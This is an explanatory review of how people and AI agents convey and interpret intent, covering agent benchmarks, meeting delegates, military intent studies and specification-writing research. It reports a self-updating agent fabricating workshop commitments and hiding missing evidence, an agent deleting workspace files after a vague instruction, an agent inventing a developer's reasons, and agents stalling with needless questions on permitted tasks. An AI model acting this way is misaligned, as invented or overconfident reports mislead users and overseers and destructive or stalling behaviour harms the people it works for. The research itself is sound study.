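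In one case, a colleague asked over chat which jobs in an experiment had failed and why, and mentioned that nothing had arrived "by email". GPT-5.6 Sol left out "by email" when it wrote down the task. In the next session it found the two failed jobs and gave the correct reasons, but sent them by chat and scored zero. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the detail and got full credit. GPT-5.6 Sol's note was a specification for itself that left out a condition, much as the model that wrote up the refund meeting left out Ines's "unless".

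The agents also listed many tasks that the employee didn't need to do. Of the 1,663 false alarms across all runs, 60% were requests that someone had already dealt with and 28% were requests to a colleague. Of the finished items that Grok 4.7 listed, it treated 88% as still open, yet it came fourth overall. The benchmark carries out only the real tasks, so false alarms don't reduce the end-to-end score. At the online shop, reopening a finished request could mean paying the same refund twice.

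Some models stopped to ask a question, or reported that they couldn't continue, much more often than others. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 41.0% of the tasks it attempted and GPT-6 Luna in 55.1%, compared with 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. This explains why GPT-6.1 Sol was the best at finding tasks but only seventh overall. In one example, GPT-6 Luna found two messages sent by the same person on the same day. One was a request to send every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more, whatever its due date, and the other was a request to send any unsent invoices that were overdue. GPT-6 Luna treated the requests as conflicting and asked which one to follow. It scored zero on both because they were separate requests and it could have carried out both.

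A careful human assistant might have asked the same question, since it is easier to delay an invoice than to take one back. But it is reasonable for AutoBuddy-Bench to penalise questions, because the request usually already contains the information an agent asks for. Before any agent starts, an automatic check confirms that every request states what the correct outcome depends on, such as the recipients or the document to update.

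Real talk isn't this complete. The benchmark's meetings appear as calendar entries, so an agent never has to interpret a discussion like the one about hampers. If it did, the same scoring could reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that guessed what "unless they turn up, you know" meant might get some credit, while one that asked Ines would get little or none. The best model's score of 0.70 therefore measures how well it handles complete requests among a lot of clutter. It would probably do worse with incomplete requests, and the models that ask more questions might then move up the ranking.

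### Commitments from a workshop with no minutes

Sometimes there is no record of a meeting at all. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that update their own instructions, memory or tools after feedback. One agent, running on Kimi K2.5, had stored a rule to infer who was responsible for something from task lists and the context of the meeting when nobody had written it down. It had also stored a rule to present such reconstructions confidently and leave out notes about missing evidence.

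A user then asked the agent to finish an email telling a colleague what a client workshop had decided. The agent found the workshop in the calendar but couldn't find any minutes. It came up with five technical commitments based on the attendees' roles and the workshop's purpose, assigned people to be accountable for them, and listed follow-up actions. It noted that it had found no formal minutes and had inferred the outcomes, but marked the draft as ready to use.

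The user prompted this by telling the agent to work out the commitments from the attendees' roles and other clues and to "present them as the confirmed workshop outcomes". Still, an agent with the same model that hadn't updated itself passed the safety check on the same request, so the stored rules probably contributed.

This trace isn't evidence of how often such failures happen, because Das and colleagues used software to search for requests on which only the self-updating agent would fail. Their count across all the requests they tried during the search is more informative. The self-updating agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%). The agents that hadn't updated themselves failed less often, in 833 attempts (24%), but were still far from safe.

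Checking the email against a transcript would have exposed the invented commitments, since there was no transcript to support them. But once the user sends the email, an agent that searches the colleague's mail for tasks, as AutoBuddy does, could list all five commitments and cite the email as evidence.

### Sending an agent to the meeting

Someone who can't attend a meeting could send an agent to speak for them. Khan and colleagues tested these *meeting delegates* by replaying the 137 AMI meetings. In each test, the first 60% of the meeting provided information about one participant's role, opinions and style, along with points they might want to make. The delegate then followed the remaining 40% turn by turn and decided when to speak. It got credit for making the same point as the real participant within a short window of turns, without inventing anything or repeating what the group had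 already covered.

Khan and colleagues compared two systems that use GPT-4o. A simple delegate reads the recent transcript and decides whether to say something. Their own system, CAPA, keeps a written record of the current topic, decisions, open questions, people's positions, points already covered and whose turn it is to speak. It updates this record after each turn, much as someone might maintain an issue map.

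| What the delegate did | Transcript only | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Made the participant's point | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke but got no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent | 51.4% | 2.5% |

In one meeting, the group asked whether there were LEDs under the remote control's buttons. The real participant replied, "Yeah, around the buttons, or in the buttons even." CAPA also suggested putting them around or inside the buttons, while the transcript-only delegate said nothing.

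The written record seems to explain much of the improvement. When Khan and colleagues replaced it with a longer stretch of transcript on 20 of the meetings, the share of points CAPA made fell by about 22 percentage points. As with the memory systems, having more text available didn't mean the model used it well. But CAPA's notes, made during the conversation, helped, whereas most of the memory systems did worse than keyword search. The notes only have to support the next few turns of one meeting, which is much easier than preserving months of chat.

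The low rate of silence is less impressive than it looks because the test concentrates on moments when the participant was about to say something substantial, so speaking is usually the right choice. A delegate that spoke this often throughout a meeting might be unbearable. Almost half of CAPA's attempts failed to earn credit. Some made a different point from the participant's list, which might have been reasonable, while others missed a qualification or came too late. CAPA seldom made things up (0.6%), but a delegate can also misrepresent someone by voicing a view they hold when they would have kept quiet.

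Another limitation of the replay is that the other people in the recording carry on as if the delegate hadn't spoken, so nobody can challenge it, change their mind because of it or rely on what it says. In a real meeting, if Renske's delegate told Tom that paying on the scan would do, he and Ines would reasonably assume that Renske had agreed. Khan and colleagues compared the delegate's words with what participants had said, but didn't ask any participants whether they would stand by the delegate's words. Renske might not, because her delegate would know only what was recorded, and she mentioned the long-standing customers after the recorder was off.

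## Military orders: whether subordinates act as the commander intended

An army commander also depends on others to act for him when he isn't there. His order sets out where each unit should go and when, but much of that is useless if a bridge is down or the enemy turns up somewhere else. Western armies therefore add an *intent statement*, a short account of the order's purpose and desired end state. Subordinates need it only when the plan stops working. The US Army's 1993 manual states that intent should guide them "even when the plan and concept of the operation no longer apply" (quoted in Shattuck and Woods, 2000, *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*).

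A brief statement of purpose can be enough for subordinates to act as their commander intended. In Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), the Canadian colonel Bernd Horn describes a platoon of fewer than 40 soldiers in Rwanda in 1994. Their commander sent them to check reports of mass killings and to reassure local people by being seen. The soldiers worked out for themselves how to hide their small numbers. They patrolled so constantly that local officials thought at least a company had arrived, and villagers began to return.

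Lucy Suchman argued in 1987 that even a good plan is a resource for action and doesn't determine it. In her view, people use a plan to get their bearings, but what they do next depends on what they find. Shattuck and Woods quote her point that readers must interpret instructions in light of "actions and circumstances that they [the instructions] never fully specify". This goes a little further than the argument about incomplete contracts, because it also applies to situations that whoever wrote the instructions foresaw. For example, someone following the 30-day refund rule still has to decide when the 30 days start.

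Shattuck and Woods also cite a study of technicians working with an expert system, in which the correct way to solve a problem departed from the prepared plan in 78% of cases. Research on nuclear power plants found that some operators kept following a rule after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without knowing enough to achieve the goal. An intent statement is supposed to give people enough knowledge to improvise and still achieve the goal.

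### What commanders write and what they leave out

US officers learn to include the purpose, the method and the end state in a statement of intent. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed a list of seven parts after studying 35 statements from US Army exercises. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) sets out his list, which could also work for the refund agent.

| Klein's component | Possible entry for the refund agent |
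|---|---|
| Purpose of the mission | Keep customers' trust without paying fraudsters |
| Desired outcome | Honest customers get their money back quickly |
| Sequence of the plan | Check the date and amount, then pay |
| Reason for the plan | A €100 ceiling limits losses like last spring's |
| Key decisions | Whether to pay or ask Renske |
| Anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) | Paying one address repeatedly for goods that nobody returns |
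| Constraints | Nothing over €100 or after 30 days |

Only eight of the 35 statements gave the higher-level purpose, although US commanders are supposed to understand the plan two levels up. More than a third of the text described the plan, which was already elsewhere in the order. Klein thought the purpose might be missing because the exercises didn't simulate the higher headquarters. Anti-goals were the rarest component, and Australian officers in a separate survey rated them the least important. An agent that had never heard of the fraud would need anti-goals stated, even though officers may be able to take them for granted.

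Commanders sometimes express their intent better aloud than in writing. One US brigade commander wrote a long statement that was mostly instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, the brigade commander explained with some irritation what mattered and why. If the battalion didn't get one particular job right, he said, another force wouldn't be able to get through.

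### Explicit and implicit intent

The Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann divide a commander's intent into two parts. *Explicit intent* is what the commander communicates, in orders or in answers to questions. *Implicit intent* is what the commander leaves unstated but expects people to understand. It comes from personal experience, military training and the wider culture. They draw the two as a pyramid with explicit intent as the small tip, and argue that units work together well when their members share both parts.

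Implicit intent overlaps with tacit knowledge, but the division differs from Collins's. Implicit intent includes both things the commander could easily have said, such as how much risk to take, and judgements that nobody could write down. The pyramid is also partly a guess. In a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book, Bryant, Blais and Baranski point out that there is no prior evidence that culture has more influence than military training, or training more than personal experience.

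Even explicit intent can be lost as orders pass down the hierarchy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Horn gave his company commanders detailed orders about likely tasks, places and how soon they might have to move. Months later he saw that one platoon commander had reduced them to three lines, which said that nobody knew what was happening, that the soldiers should be ready to move, and that they might do security work anywhere.

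### Shattuck's experiment

Lawrence Shattuck tested how well intent passes from one level of command to the next in four US Army battalions. The battalion commanders and their staffs had a week to write a battalion order, including an intent statement, based on a brigade's order. Each battalion's four company commanders then wrote orders for their companies and briefed the battalion commander on those orders.

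A researcher read all these orders and invented two situations for each battalion. In one, something stopped a company from completing its mission, though the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods thought the intent statements gave enough guidance for a response in both situations.

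The battalion commanders first said what they expected their company commanders to do. The company commanders then thought aloud on video as they decided, and the battalion commanders watched the videos and judged whether the responses matched their intent. Each of the 16 company commanders responded to two situations, for a total of 32 episodes.

| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander saw a match, and the researchers agreed | 11 |
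| The battalion commander saw a match, but the company commander had misread the situation and got there by accident | 3 |
| The battalion commander saw a match because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines", but the decision was substantially different | 3 |
| The battalion commander saw no match | 15 |

The battalion commanders therefore accepted 17 responses (53%), and the researchers 11 (34%). In the three accidental matches, the company commanders stayed where they were, as their superiors wanted, but for the wrong reason. The mistake came to light only because they were thinking aloud, which is a point in favour of the method that Goguen and Linde distrusted.

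Successful company commanders first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion's order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Unsuccessful commanders generally didn't mention the intent statement. One planned a response he wouldn't have had time to complete. Others ignored information about the enemy or waited for more of it. Some stuck to their assigned mission when a major event nearby threatened the whole operation.

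Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, also notes that some battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of standard military terms such as "delay". Comparing the two orders might not reveal this, because both could contain the same word. Holder also points out that officers who had served together longer didn't do noticeably better. Their time together ranged from one week to 21 months, but with 16 company commanders the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

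### How much the 34% can show

If the statements were sufficient, company commanders misinterpreted them or failed to consult them. In terms of the refund example, the instructions were kept but misread. But the researchers who considered the statements sufficient had studied the orders closely and designed the situations themselves. A company commander under pressure may reasonably have found the same text less clear.

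The sample is also small. Even if the 32 episodes had been independent, a 95% confidence interval for the match rate would run from about 20% to 52%. They weren't independent, because each company commander appears twice and one badly worded statement could have caused mismatches in all eight of a battalion's episodes. The study also had no comparison group without an intent statement, so the statements may have helped a great deal despite the many mismatches, or they may have made no difference.

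The standard for a match is also open to question. The battalion commanders compared each response with the one they had expected, rather than judging whether it served their purpose. Stewart distinguishes between using intent to set a boundary within which subordinates find their own solution and using it to steer them towards a particular one. He thinks Shattuck leaned towards the second. Steering makes it easier to coordinate several units, but it can suppress the initiative that intent statements are meant to allow.

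If intent is a boundary, the three responses "along the right lines" should probably count, which would raise the total to 14 of 32 (44%). Some of the 15 rejected responses might count too, but nobody asked the battalion commanders. Excluding the three accidental matches still seems right, because an officer who misread the situation may not match the commander's intent next time. The exact percentage deserves little weight, but these trained officers had an intent statement and had briefed their plans to the commander who wrote it, and they still often did something he didn't expect.

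### What later studies add

Shattuck and Woods partly blamed the statements' method sections, which often described a single path to the end state and so didn't help a company that found that path blocked. They thought a statement should define a range of acceptable solutions instead.

Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) tested a similar idea in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, using a simulated law-enforcement task. They measured how closely participants' interpretations agreed by having them rank possible courses of action. Holder reports that some intent statements prescribed particular actions, while others gave priorities for choosing between actions, such as how to weigh risk and cost. The priorities led to closer agreement and helped people adapt. A similar priority for the refund agent would be how much fraud the shop will tolerate to avoid annoying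 an honest customer. Renske and Tom might disagree about that, and it would be useful to find out before the agent started work.

Stewart's chapter in Stouffer and Farley's book describes a direct test of understanding in a multinational exercise. More than 100 people judged whether statements about the commander's intent were true or false. They were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. People from the non-English-speaking countries did worse but were just as confident, so asking them whether they had understood wouldn't have revealed the problem.

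Teams organisationally closer to the commander did better, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart suggests that orders concentrate on what the commander wants, so people need implicit intent to recognise what he doesn't want. If so, anti-goals would be especially useful to outsiders, even though officers rated them the least important part of the statement.

### Testing whether someone has understood

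One common safeguard is the *brief-back*, in which the recipient explains the instructions in their own words. It can catch a misheard detail or a different understanding of a term. But the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had already briefed their orders back, and most of their responses still didn't match what their superiors intended. They had explained how they would carry out the plan, which probably gave their superiors little idea of what they would do if it failed. A rehearsal can have the same weakness if everything in it goes as planned.

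Shattuck and Woods suggest testing subordinates on invented situations. Shattuck also proposed turning his experiment into training, in which the commander and each subordinate respond separately to the same situation and then compare their reasoning on video. British researchers built a similar computer exercise in which trainees write an order, receive an update and answer questions such as what their top three priorities are. Stewart reports favourable feedback from its users, but this doesn't show that they understood intent better afterwards.

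An invented situation, such as five €95 requests from one address, can also remind the principal of something he forgot to say. Giving the agent the same situation afterwards would show whether it had understood, but somebody has to think of the situation first.

### Giving intent to machines

In 2017, Holder expected that robots would not soon be able to use much implicit knowledge, so people would have to write the necessary parts as rules. Language models have made this prediction look too pessimistic, at least for knowledge that appears in published writing, but they would still lack information about what a particular battalion commander means by "delay".

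*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja et al., 2022) tested whether a model could extract intent from a description of a strategy. Its 230 participants placed troops in the board game Risk, described their strategy in writing, scored six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, and chose up to eight constraints. A small language model trained on these examples recovered the goals and constraints better than both the average human interpreter and the ChatGPT of the time. But the goals were fixed in advance and the constraints came from a list of 190, so players could not select a purpose outside them. The test also ended at the translation, so it did not show what could go wrong when the strategy was carried out.

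According to *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025), military planners who want software to evaluate possible plans currently have to program the commander's intent by hand. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes extracting the intent of the next two commanders up the chain of command from the written order. This can work only if the order contains that intent, and most of the intent statements Klein studied left out the higher-level purpose.

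*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes how agents built on language models could take in a transcript of a commander's spoken intent, split a goal into smaller ones and reorder them if, for example, communications failed. Intent statements are meant to allow this kind of initiative, but it would be hard to check. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence looks the same from outside as one that has misread the commander. Inspecting the agent's interpretation before it acts is one way to tell them apart. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) takes this approach with robots by representing an instruction's meaning separately from the plan for carrying it out.

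In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent only the instruction "Protect the environment", and it deleted some of the files in its workspace. They thought the agent had misunderstood the instruction and that its accumulated memory had contributed. A brief-back would probably have shown that the agent and the user had different things in mind. This is only one incident, though, and the agent usually just gave advice when it received other vague requests, such as to help the user make money.

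In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that as military robots become more autonomous, people should move from closely controlling them to commanding them. They illustrate this with an imagined operation, so it remains untested. A version of Shattuck's experiment would be a good test, and easier to run with agents than with officers. Researchers could give the same agent the same order hundreds of times, with and without the intent statement, and then disrupt the plan. The commander would still need to say which responses were acceptable, including ones he hadn't thought of.

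## Specifications for software agents and the questions that complete them

A programmer who gives a coding agent a task is in a position like the commander's, but can run the finished code to see whether it works. Many programmers therefore start with a short request, look at what the agent builds and ask for corrections, a style known as *vibe coding*. In *spec-driven development*, the programmer and the agent write a specification first, and the agent works from it.

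### Writing the specification before the code

In 2025 GitHub released Spec Kit, a set of templates and commands for writing specifications for software agents. Each stage before coding produces text that the agent reads later.

| Stage | What the agent reads | What it writes | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | The person's instructions | Rules for the whole project | Which rules are binding |
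| Specify | A description of what the person wants and why | User stories, requirements and criteria for success | Whether this is what they want |
| Clarify (optional) | The specification | A few questions, then the answers | The answers |
| Plan | The principles and the specification | The technology and design | Whether the design is suitable |
| Tasks | The plan and the specification | An ordered list of small jobs | Whether anything is missing |
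| Implement | All of the above | The code | Whether to accept it |

If Renske pasted in the refund meeting transcript as her description, she could strike the photograph from the requirements when she reviewed them. The agent would bring up the fraud in its clarifying questions only if it suspected there was something to ask about.

Evidence that writing the specification first improves the software is thin. *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding* (Zigler, 2026) describes a five-hour hackathon in which twelve teams built prototypes using a publisher's archive. Zigler spent about two hours preparing ten planning documents, a product specification and a list of 64 small tasks. Some of this material came from twenty minutes of dictation about how students learn, based on Zigler's experience as a teacher. Four agents working in parallel then built a research site for classrooms. It had bugs, but Zigler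 didn't have to change the basic design.

Nobody built the same site without the preparation, so this encouraging account of turning talk into instructions can't show how much the preparation helped. Zigler both developed the site and wrote the account, and has a background in teaching and software that most people lack. The contrast with the other teams may also be smaller than it sounds, because although most teams reportedly began coding within fifteen minutes, Zigler classified seven of the twelve, including Zigler's own, as planning before they coded.

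*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. GPT-6 Luna attempted 100 coding tasks with a total of 186 extra requirements from simulated users, such as an explanation for a student or a way for a shop owner to undo a change. The agent met every requirement on 19 tasks when users revealed them gradually, and on 20 when users listed them all at the start. Each version was run only once, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested a list of requirements rather than a full specification with a plan. The users also stated every requirement eventually, so writing a specification first might help more with requirements that a user would otherwise never mention.

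### What models do with what the prompt leaves out

Leaving out a requirement does no harm if the model would have met it anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, GPT-4o's suggestions and mistakes that models had made, keeping only those that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated ten requirements, and the researchers checked the output against all 20.

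A model counted as guessing an unstated requirement if its output met that requirement at least 98% of the time. Models did so in 41.1% of cases. They were good at guessing requirements about format (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, and much worse at guessing those that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. A refund agent would therefore probably write polite, tidy messages without being told to, but would be more likely to miss the exception for spoiled hampers.

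The guesses also changed when the models were updated. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, the models met 5.9% of the unstated requirements at least 20 percentage points less often, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the chance that the output was easy to skim fell by 48%. A company that had never written down this requirement might not think to test for it.

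Stating every requirement in the prompt caused other problems. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average, breaking about three per response, and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim may break other rules about its format. But models also met many requirements less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o, for instance, became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples. Yang and colleagues attribute this to models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once, which is plausible, although the experiment did not measure the cause.

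They also had software choose which requirements to include in the prompt, leaving out those the model met by default. This improved Llama 3.3's average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. However, an update is more likely to break the omitted requirements. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the full list and testing every requirement, even those missing from the prompt. The shop would then have a long document for checking the agent and a shorter one for instructing it.

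All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date. PersonaCodeBench provides some evidence on whether extra requirements still interfere with the original task. GPT-6 Luna completed the original coding task in only 24 of 100 cases when it was given extra requirements, compared with 45 when it wasn't. But the version without extra requirements also didn't make the agent satisfy the user at each stage before continuing. The designers had also looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna could complete in their original form but not with the additions, which would exaggerate the difference. No task had more than three extra requirements, so the result can't show how a current model would handle 19.

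A checklist can help people decide what to state. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) used software to write a checklist for each kind of task. The software tried out drafts and improved those that led to correct answers. The checklist for small programming tasks included stating whether a function changes its input and whether it keeps items in order. Vague prompts had reduced performance by up to 95.3%, and the checklists recovered much of this. When a model used a checklist to decide what to ask, the share of its programs that passed the tests rose by about 33 percentage points after ten turns. The main experiments used older models, and no real users followed the checklists. Instead, a model that was given the correct answer wrote the fuller prompts.

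### Conventions that an agent doesn't know it lacks

A checklist for refund agents wouldn't include what happened at this particular shop last spring. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the software equivalent, the unwritten conventions of a particular project. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks in a test based on specialised projects. Giving the agent all the existing code that the correct solution depended on raised its success rate by only about a fifth. Having it summarise what it could learn from that code added about another 5%.

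In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a program for answering questions from documents. Its code ran without an error and failed every test, because it broke two conventions:

- The project puts each user's question into a fixed template before searching, so it must put the document passages into the same template. Otherwise the search works less well.
- The function must register its language model in a shared directory, because other parts of the program look for it there. Otherwise they silently use a default model.

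Nobody had written these rules down. The agent never looked for them, and its reasoning showed no sign that it thought anything was missing. Letting it ask questions probably wouldn't have helped, since it had no reason to ask about either rule.

Jiang and colleagues propose to solve this by having the agent practice. Their system deletes the contents of an existing function, has the agent write it again, and runs both versions on the same inputs. Where the results differ, the agent tries to correct its version and then writes a note about what it had missed. The system later shows the agent this note whenever it opens related code, so the agent doesn't have to realize that it needs the note. This raised DeepSeek's success rate from 19.1% to 32.1% and GPT-5.5's from 16.0% to 42.8%. Qwen3.6-Plus only improved from 26.0% to 27.5%, so the benefit varies a lot between models.

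Practice works here because there is correct code to compare with. In Collins's terms, both conventions are relational, since a colleague could have explained either in a sentence. The shop could try something similar by having its agent decide last year's refund requests without seeing the staff's decisions. Where the agent would have paid a refund that Renske refused, someone could ask her why. She might well mention the fraud. But a comparison with past decisions would also teach the agent any mistakes the staff had made.

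### Questions before a formal specification

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's questions lead to better specifications. The study used 189 programming tasks from the Verina benchmark, with specifications written in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Each specification has a *precondition*, which must hold for the input, and a *postcondition*, which must hold for the result. For a program that averages a list of numbers, the precondition might be that the list isn't empty.

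1. **Analysis.** An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a short description of the task and lists the choices it leaves open.
2. **Questions.** The agent asks a simulated developer up to three questions, or up to ten in another version. The developer is also Sonnet 4.6, but can see the correct specification, the finished program and the test inputs. It may answer only what the agent asks, in ordinary language.
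3. **Description.** The agent writes a fuller description of the task.
4. **Translation.** A model turns this description into Lean. For comparison, the same model also works directly from the original description.
5. **Checking.** Verina's software checks that the Lean is valid, then tests whether the specification allows what it should and rules out what it shouldn't.

The table shows the share of specifications that passed every check.

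| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

The best result was a net gain of 12 tasks, or 6.3 percentage points, with GPT-5.6 and up to three questions. In that test, 24 specifications that had failed now passed, and 12 that had passed now failed. If the questions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6.5% of the time, and this was the strongest of the eight results. When Sonnet 4.6 did everything, it passed five fewer tasks with up to three questions and eight fewer with up to ten, which could easily be chance. The study therefore gives weak evidence that questions help some combinations of models, and no firm evidence that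 they harm others.

Raising the limit from three questions to ten didn't help overall, though the agent asked about seven questions on average instead of 2.6. With GPT-5.6, the extra questions seemed to help with harder tasks and hurt with easier ones. The agent held a new conversation for each combination of models, so the differences between rows don't show which model uses the answers best.

Despite these gains, more than a third of the specifications were still wrong or impossible to confirm, even when the developer knew the correct answer and replied to every question.

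### Why a clearer description can produce a worse specification

A fuller description gives the translating model more to express and more chances to make a mistake. When Sonnet 4.6 did everything, 162 of its 189 specifications were valid Lean without questions, but only 147 were valid after up to three questions. Among the valid specifications, the share that passed rose from 70% to 74%. The answers may have improved the content even though fewer specifications passed overall, but the tasks that produced valid Lean weren't the same each time, so this comparison is only suggestive. Most of the decline was in the postconditions, which describe what the program has to achieve.

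A model can also write a valid specification that is weaker than its earlier one. In one task, GPT-5.6 first required the result to be exactly what remained after filtering a list. When it worked from the fuller description, it required only that certain items belong to the result and that the result be part of the original list. Unlike the original requirement, conditions like these can allow a program to drop a repeated item, and the new version failed.

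In other cases, the specification's meaning may not have changed. Verina's software sometimes can't decide whether a specification is right, and Allaham and colleagues count this as a failure. For a task that involved finding the longest opening shared by two lists of characters, the original specification required that no shared opening be longer than the result, and the software couldn't confirm it. After three questions, the translating model wrote five simpler conditions that the software could confirm. This counts as a gain, although nothing showed that the original was wrong.

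One question corrected an error in a specification that GPT-5.6 had written. The specification allowed 1 as the average of 1 and 0, but the program should round down to 0. The agent asked whether the result had to fall within a range or equal an exact division, and the developer chose exact division.

The fuller descriptions sometimes included things the developer hadn't said. In the task about shared openings, the developer had listed the five conditions without explaining them. The agent wrote that the developer had chosen the form of the last one because it avoided a more complicated statement and was easier to prove things about. It also reported that the developer had never considered a further point, though it hadn't asked about it. Neither addition did any harm here, but the first is an invented reason, which could mislead an agent later. Nobody scored the descriptions separately,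 so we don't know how common such additions were.

### Asking for a requirement and hearing one

Other tests measure the questions themselves. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) had GPT-4o make each of 750 programming problems unclear in three ways: removing the goal, removing technical details, or replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Eleven coding agents then questioned a simulated user who answered from a script.

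The best, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing details and needed about 1.5 turns for each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed 2.4 turns for each, because it tended to ask one question at a time, with each answer leading to another question, whereas GPT5-Coder put several questions in one message. Aider-GPT5 recovered 40%. Clarification can make a large difference on problems like these. GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89% of the clear versions but 9% of the unclear ones. It did worst on vague terms, probably because an instruction like "clean up" looks complete, which makes the problem harder to spot than a missing detail.

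These scores overstate the agents' ability in one important respect, because Li and colleagues instructed them to ask for clarification. The agent in the PRAXIS example had no such instruction and did not detect a gap. ClarEval therefore measures how well agents ask questions once they have detected that something is missing.

In PersonaCodeBench, an agent hardly needs to ask questions, because the simulated user volunteers each requirement and complains if the agent doesn't meet it. The difficulty is doing what the user wants without spoiling the original task. GPT-6 Astra managed both in 48% of cases, the highest score of any model. In one case, a shop owner needed to be able to undo a change to some software. The agent made the change, wrote a script to undo it and tested the script, but didn't reapply the change afterwards, so the software was left as it had been before.

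The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, since ClarEval uses short, self-contained problems and older models, while PersonaCodeBench uses long tasks in large projects. Together they suggest that asking good questions isn't enough. An agent might learn from Ines in one turn that spoiled hampers are an exception, then forget this while trying to address Tom's concern about fraud.

### Language models as interviewers

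An agent that asks a few questions about a task still needs someone to have defined it, whereas an interviewer has to find out from scratch what the person wants. *LLMREI* describes a chatbot based on GPT-4o that conducted 33 such interviews with students, who played the owner of a hair salon or the manager of a ski resort after reading a description of the role.

The researchers tried two sets of instructions. One was three sentences long and told the bot to "bombard" the customer with questions, one or two at a time. The other contained detailed guidelines for requirements interviews. Reviewers noticed slightly fewer mistakes with the long version, and overall the bot made about as many as trained students had in an earlier study. But the bot found more of the requirements with the short version, 60.9% in full and another 12.8% in part. It also asked more questions that built on the customer's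 answers or introduced its own ideas, such as appointment reminders and loyalty schemes.

The bot's own ideas sometimes steered the conversation. When it asked one customer to describe how a booking would work, she said she wasn't sure and asked for help, so the bot supplied a scenario. The human analysts in the summer-camp experiment also added their own ideas. But if a company sent the same bot to interview a thousand employees, it might collect the bot's suggestion a thousand times and mistake it for a widespread demand.

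The 60.9% is also hard to interpret, because it is a share of 20 requirements that the researchers took from the two descriptions, which the students had just read. A bot that misses a quarter of what someone read a few minutes ago might miss much more of what a salon owner has taken for granted for years. But the researchers counted only the requirements that appeared in each interview's summary, so the interviews may have drawn out more than the figure reflects.

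*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* looked at single questions instead of whole interviews. The researchers recorded 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Of the 146 follow-up questions, 98% depended on no more than the four previous turns, which suggests that software could propose the next question from very little context. GPT-4o then wrote follow-up questions for 20 points in the interviews. People recruited online rated them about the same as the interviewers' own questions for relevance, clarity and how informative the answers were likely to be.

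In another experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each rewrote questions to avoid a particular mistake, such as accepting an unclear answer or failing to draw out tacit knowledge. Raters preferred GPT-4o's version in 87 of 128 comparisons. The experiment used only one analyst, though, and nobody put the questions to an interviewee. Raters could mistake fluency for usefulness, and they might well have given a poor rating to Ferrari's clumsy but useful question about .jpg and .tiff files.

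### What a simulated user already knows

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people or models who had the answers before the conversation started. The developer in Allaham and colleagues' study had the correct specification, ClarEval's users had a script, and the students in the LLMREI study had a description of their role. Such tests can show whether an agent extracts information the principal already has, but not what happens when the principal hasn't decided yet, as with the physician who paused for ten seconds and then changed the purpose of his software.

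Simulated users can also answer questions that would confuse most people. In the task about shared openings, the agent asked how many separate conditions the postcondition should have. The simulated developer had access to the conditions, so it replied that there were five and listed them. A human developer might not have known, or might have picked a number to be helpful.

Allaham and colleagues suggest hiding parts of the correct answer from the simulated developer and adding omissions, doubts and contradictions, to see how quickly the results get worse. That would be a useful test of robustness, but somebody would have to decide which mistakes to add, and simulated users already make some that people probably wouldn't. In one PersonaCodeBench session, the simulated user insisted for three turns that it could see no changes, although the records showed that the agent had made them. The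 agent kept checking its work and repeating its tests.

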